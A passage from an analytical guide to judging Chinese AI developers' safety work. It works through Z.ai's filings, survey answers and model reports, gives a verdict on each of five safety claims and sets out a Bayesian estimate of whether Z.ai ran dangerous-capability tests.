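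Hu notes that in some of the evaluations involving the recent break-ins, the testers had switched off the protections that come with public products, so the results don't directly measure the risk of everyday use. Such a test can still be the right one for a model with open weights, because anyone who downloads the model can leave the protections out.

### Testing in English or Chinese

English-only tests can miss safeguards that a developer built for Chinese. A company preparing for a Chinese security assessment has good reason to focus on Chinese questions and keywords, since most of its users in mainland China will write in Chinese.

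A model might refuse 95% of harmful requests in Chinese but only 70% of the same requests in English. An English-only tester might conclude that its developer had put little effort into safety. A Chinese-only tester would overestimate how safe the model is for users abroad. A tester who used both languages would see that the developer had done a good deal of safety work, mostly for Chinese-speaking users.

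Translating an English test into Chinese is not enough to make it fair. CAICT has observed that foreign tests tend to emphasize frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. A fair test needs questions on both, in both languages, with all answers judged by the same standard. If a model reliably refuses politically forbidden questions in Chinese but often answers questions about weapons in either language, its developer probably put more effort into content safety than into stopping the model from helping with weapons.

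## A worked assessment: Z.ai

Z.ai has not published a safety framework, but there is more evidence about its safety work than there is for most Chinese developers. It signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026. Since it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, it has also had to publish documents for investors.

### Five claims and where to look

"Does Z.ai do safety work?" is too vague to answer, so an assessor should split it into claims that a document could confirm or refute.

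| Claim | English search terms | Chinese search terms | What finding nothing would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai tests its models' content before release | GLM safety evaluation, red team | 内容安全, 安全评估, 蓝军 | Very little, because Chinese law requires such tests for public chatbots anyway |
| Z.ai runs dangerous-capability tests before release | GLM with biosecurity, cyberattack or loss of control | 危险能力评估, 前沿风险, 失控 | Some evidence against, though many developers that test publish nothing |
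| Z.ai has a written internal framework with danger thresholds | safety framework, risk threshold | 安全框架, 风险阈值 | Little, because companies keep most internal rules private |
| A person or committee can stop a release | ethics committee, release approval | 伦理委员会, 上线审批 | Little, because few companies explain who has this power |
| Outsiders test for dangerous capabilities before release | third-party evaluation, external testing | 第三方评测, 信通院 | More than for the other claims, because outside testers may publish too |

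Searching only for "Z.ai" would miss much of the record. Qi reports in *China's Zhipu AI launches US$560 million share sale* that the company is officially called Knowledge Atlas Technology and uses the name Z.ai abroad. Its Chinese name is 北京智谱华章科技股份有限公司, often shortened to 智谱. Hong Kong documents write this in traditional characters (智譜), so an assessor should search for both forms.

The Hong Kong stock exchange's website has Z.ai's documents under stock code 2513. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* describes the two companies' prospectuses as gold mines of information, including on their views of AI and their internal culture. The exchange also carries announcements of new models, such as Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Launch of GLM-5.2* from June 2026, though GLM-5.3 has come out since. More documents should follow, because Bamboo Works' *Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas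 seeks A-share return* reports that Z.ai announced plans for a Shanghai listing less than six months after its first. The Shanghai listing will require another long prospectus, this time in Chinese.

Nearly all the evidence below comes from English documents available as of autumn 2026. Where no safety work turned up, that is weaker evidence that Z.ai hasn't done it than it would be after a full search in Chinese.

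### What Z.ai tells investors

Z.ai's fullest account of its safety work is its first *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026), which covers 2025. An ethics committee reviews each model before development and again before Z.ai launches a service. The company lists internal rules on ethics review, security self-assessment, monitoring, updates and the retirement of old models. Its content filter uses more than 500,000 sensitive terms, fifty times the minimum in the national standard, and a "Blue Team" tests the defenses by attacking them.

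English readers could easily misunderstand two of these terms. Z.ai's "review before release" appears under content generation, so it probably means checking text before users see it rather than testing a model before launch. Western security teams usually call the attackers the red team and the defenders the blue team, but many Chinese companies use 蓝军 ("blue army") for staff who play the attacker. Someone who searched only for "red team" could miss Z.ai's red-teaming.

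Z.ai doesn't mention any dangerous-capability tests in its sections on ethics and information security. It has filters meant to stop people from using its models for cyberattacks, and it prohibits using them to develop lethal autonomous weapons. These measures restrict how customers use the models without testing the models' capabilities.

A listed company can get into trouble for misleading investors, so these statements deserve more trust than a marketing page. But Z.ai wrote them itself, and at least one of its figures looks calculated rather than counted. Z.ai reports 37,480 attendances at training sessions in 2025, which is exactly 937 employees times 40 sessions. Every employee would have had to attend every session, in a year when 445 people left. A footnote also gives the number of permanent staff as 1,094, not 937. Careless training figures are a reason not to treat the ethics section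 as an audited account, though they don't make it false.

### What Z.ai told the survey

The survey answers are more useful because they include some unflattering admissions. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had not commissioned any independent organization to test its most capable model for dangerous capabilities before release, and that it had not published a safety framework.

Another question asked companies to describe their technical safety research teams and gave dangerous-capability evaluations as an example of such research. Z.ai named one team, a Safety Center with "10+" technical staff, about 1% of its workforce. It described the team's work as immediate product safety, including jailbreak prevention and classifiers that detect harmful content.

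Other answers were more favorable. Z.ai said it had released the same version of its flagship model that went through the final safety evaluations. It ticked all five elements of emergency response on the form, including a live drill in the past year and a tested ability to return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours. It also said it had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control, which it hadn't published because the field was developing quickly and the solutions were uncertain.

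On a multiple-choice question about its framework, Z.ai selected "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". The institute wrote that option, so the "yet" isn't evidence that a framework is coming. The question about model versions had no option for a company that had done no final safety evaluations, so Z.ai's answer is only weak evidence that it did any.

It is also unclear which model Z.ai meant. The form lists GLM-4.6, from September 2025, as Z.ai's most capable model, but OpenAI answered about GPT-5.5 even though the form lists the older GPT-5.

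### What the GLM-5 report leaves out

*GLM-5* (2026), by Z.ai and Tsinghua University, describes how they trained the flagship model Z.ai released that February. In the general reinforcement learning stage, they rewarded the model for correctness, emotional intelligence and the quality of its work on particular tasks. Safety is not one of these goals. The eight benchmarks at the start of the report cover reasoning, coding and work as an agent.

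It seems more likely that Z.ai trained GLM-5 to refuse bad requests and left this out of its account of the training than that it gave the model no safety training. The next version, GLM-5.1, did about as well as GPT-5.5 on AIR-Bench, and models seldom learn to refuse that reliably by accident. Z.ai could have added the training between the two versions, or the model could have learned to refuse from another company's model. But Z.ai told investors that it trains its models on human feedback to keep their output in line with human values. If the company leaves out safety training, it may also leave out safety tests.

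The American state laws don't appear to have required Z.ai to publish more about GLM-5. The model uses 40 billion parameters for each token, and Z.ai trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, training took about 6.8 × 10^24 operations, a fifteenth of the computing threshold. Z.ai is also too small to count as a large developer. It used 1,124,032 kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or 15.5 for every 10,000 yuan of revenue, which puts its revenue at about 724 million yuan (roughly $100 million), a fifth of the revenue threshold.

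### A verdict on each claim

The assessment uses four verdicts. A claim is established if its probability is at least 95%, probable if it is between 70% and 95%, unknown if it is between 30% and 70%, and improbable if it is below 30%. These limits are a matter of choice. A claim is also unknown if its verdict changes when the assessor tries other reasonable assumptions.

| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against | Who supplied it, and when | Verdict |
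|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content tests before release | Legal duty to test public chatbots; filters, attack tests and a safety team | The filing covers the chatbot, not every downloadable model | Chinese regulators, 2023; Z.ai, 2026 | Established for the chatbot, probable for each new model |
| Dangerous-capability tests before release | Promise made in Seoul | No published results found; the only safety team that Z.ai named works on product safety | Z.ai, 2024 and 2026; SemiAnalysis, September 2026 | Unknown |
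| Written internal framework with danger thresholds | Internal rules on algorithms; unpublished plan for advanced AI | No published framework or thresholds | Z.ai, 2026 | Unknown |
| A body able to stop a release | Ethics committee reviews models before launch | No clear governance structure; no example of a refusal | Z.ai, 2026; outside reviewers, July 2026 | Probable |
| Outside dangerous-capability tests before release | None found | Z.ai's answer that it commissioned none | Z.ai, 2026 | Improbable |

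The evidence for content tests is strongest for Z.ai's chatbot, 智谱清言, which needed a security assessment to launch. It was among the first services to open to the Chinese public under the Interim Measures, at the end of August 2023. But the launch came more than two years before GLM-5, and publishing GLM-5's weights apparently required no filing. For new models, an assessor has to rely on Z.ai's description of its work and on how well the models refuse in outside tests.

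Z.ai very probably has written rules about AI risk. It is certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, which requires a company to show an auditor documented procedures. However, the standard largely leaves each company to decide which risks matter to it. Z.ai could pass with thorough rules on content and privacy and none on biological weapons, so the certificate doesn't show whether it has danger thresholds.

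The ethics committee conducts a review before launch, which implies that it can block a launch. Z.ai doesn't say whether the chief executive can overrule the committee, a question reviewers also raised about OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The verdict of "probable" therefore covers only the committee's formal power. That power matters more at Z.ai than at a company that keeps its weights private, because Z.ai can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

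Z.ai's admission about outside tests is believable because a "yes" would have made the company look better. The question covered only independent organizations that Z.ai had commissioned, so a state laboratory that tested a model at the government's request wouldn't count. CAICT tested four GLM models, but those models were already public. Regulators also reviewed the chatbot's security assessment, which concerned content.

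### Dangerous-capability tests in numbers

The assessor has to make the second claim precise before putting a probability on it. Here it means that Z.ai ran at least one dangerous-capability test, for any frontier risk, before releasing a flagship model between September 2025 and June 2026. All the numbers below are judgments, and another assessor could reasonably choose different ones.

A prior of 30% seems fair for a leading Chinese developer. No Chinese law requires these tests, but Z.ai's models are capable enough that a careful company would want to run them, and DeepSeek has reportedly run its own. Three pieces of evidence change this figure.

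First, Z.ai doesn't seem to have published any results, based on searches by SemiAnalysis and the Future of Life Institute. If 60% of Chinese developers that test publish nothing, compared with 98% of those that don't test, the likelihood ratio is 0.61.

Z.ai's description of its safety team also counts against the claim. Perhaps 30% of developers that run dangerous-capability tests would mention only product safety when asked about such research, compared with 75% of those that don't. That gives a ratio of 0.4.

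Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments but missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework. Together, these facts count slightly in favor of the view that it tests its models for safety. A company that tests is more likely to sign, but also more likely to have a framework ready on time. If 15% of companies that test and 10% of companies that don't would sign and then publish nothing, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 in favor of testing.

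A prior of 30% is odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. Multiplying by the three ratios gives odds of 0.43 × 0.61 × 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.157, or a probability of about 14%. The table shows the same calculation with other values.

| | Less favorable | Central | More favorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| No published results | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Only product safety mentioned | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
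| Signed in Seoul, published no framework | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Probability that Z.ai tested | 1% | 14% | 52% |

The claim is improbable on the central estimate. But the entries in the more favorable column are all plausible, and they make the claim slightly more likely than not. The verdict is therefore "unknown", although the evidence leans against the claim.

One more survey answer could change the result if it is Z.ai's. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether, before release, they had trained their current model to excel at dangerous tasks to find out how dangerous it could become. One company answered "partial", meaning in no more than two areas, and named deceptive alignment and autonomy. The answer appears in a table with those of four other companies, and text copied from the PDF loses the table's columns, so an assessor should check the PDF itself to see which company gave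 it.

The calculation above leaves this answer out. If it is Z.ai's, the company has claimed to run a dangerous-capability test. The assessor should then judge the whole survey form again, because one company supplied all the answers. Suppose developers that test are three times as likely as those that don't to fill in the form this way, describing only a product-safety team but claiming a partial test. Using a ratio of 3 instead of 0.4 raises the central estimate from 14% to 54%, though the new estimate would still depend on an unverified answer to a multiple-choice question.

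Counting the same evidence twice can distort the result just as much. METR's list, Z.ai's own survey answer and its low grade for Safety Frameworks all reflect Z.ai's missing framework, which the calculation already includes under the Seoul commitments. An assessor who treated these as three new pieces of evidence, with a ratio of 0.6 each, would cut the probability from 14% to 3% without learning anything new. The same mistake can favor Z.ai. The investor report and the survey answers both describe its safety work, but Z.ai wrote both, so they don't confirm each other.

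These figures don't apply to GLM-5.3, which came later. To compile the list of software vulnerabilities, which Z.ai has taken offline, somebody must have run this model on real software and recorded what it found. That is close to testing whether the model could help with a cyberattack. The list doesn't show that Z.ai did this before release or for safety reasons. It does make it more likely that GLM-5.3 was tested for cyberattack capabilities, but not that it was tested for biological ones.

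### Two sentences rewritten

A critic might write, "Z.ai does no safety work." The content tests alone make this false, and the central estimate of 14% is too high to rule out dangerous-capability tests. The evidence supports a longer sentence:

Z.ai had to test its chatbot's content before launch, and it reports having a product-safety team. But as of autumn 2026, we had found no published tests of its models for dangerous capabilities, and Z.ai says it commissioned no outside tests of this kind before releasing its flagship model.

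A defender might write, "Z.ai has a robust safety program." The company's documents describe a program, but "robust" is a claim about how well it works, and Z.ai gives no test scores or examples of a release that its committee stopped. A defensible version would be:

Z.ai says it filters content, tests its defenses by attacking them, and has a committee review models before launch, but outsiders can't tell how strict these checks are or whether they cover risks such as biological weapons.

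Both versions name Z.ai as the source of its own claims. The first also needs its date, because the Shanghai prospectus or a late safety report could make it outdated.
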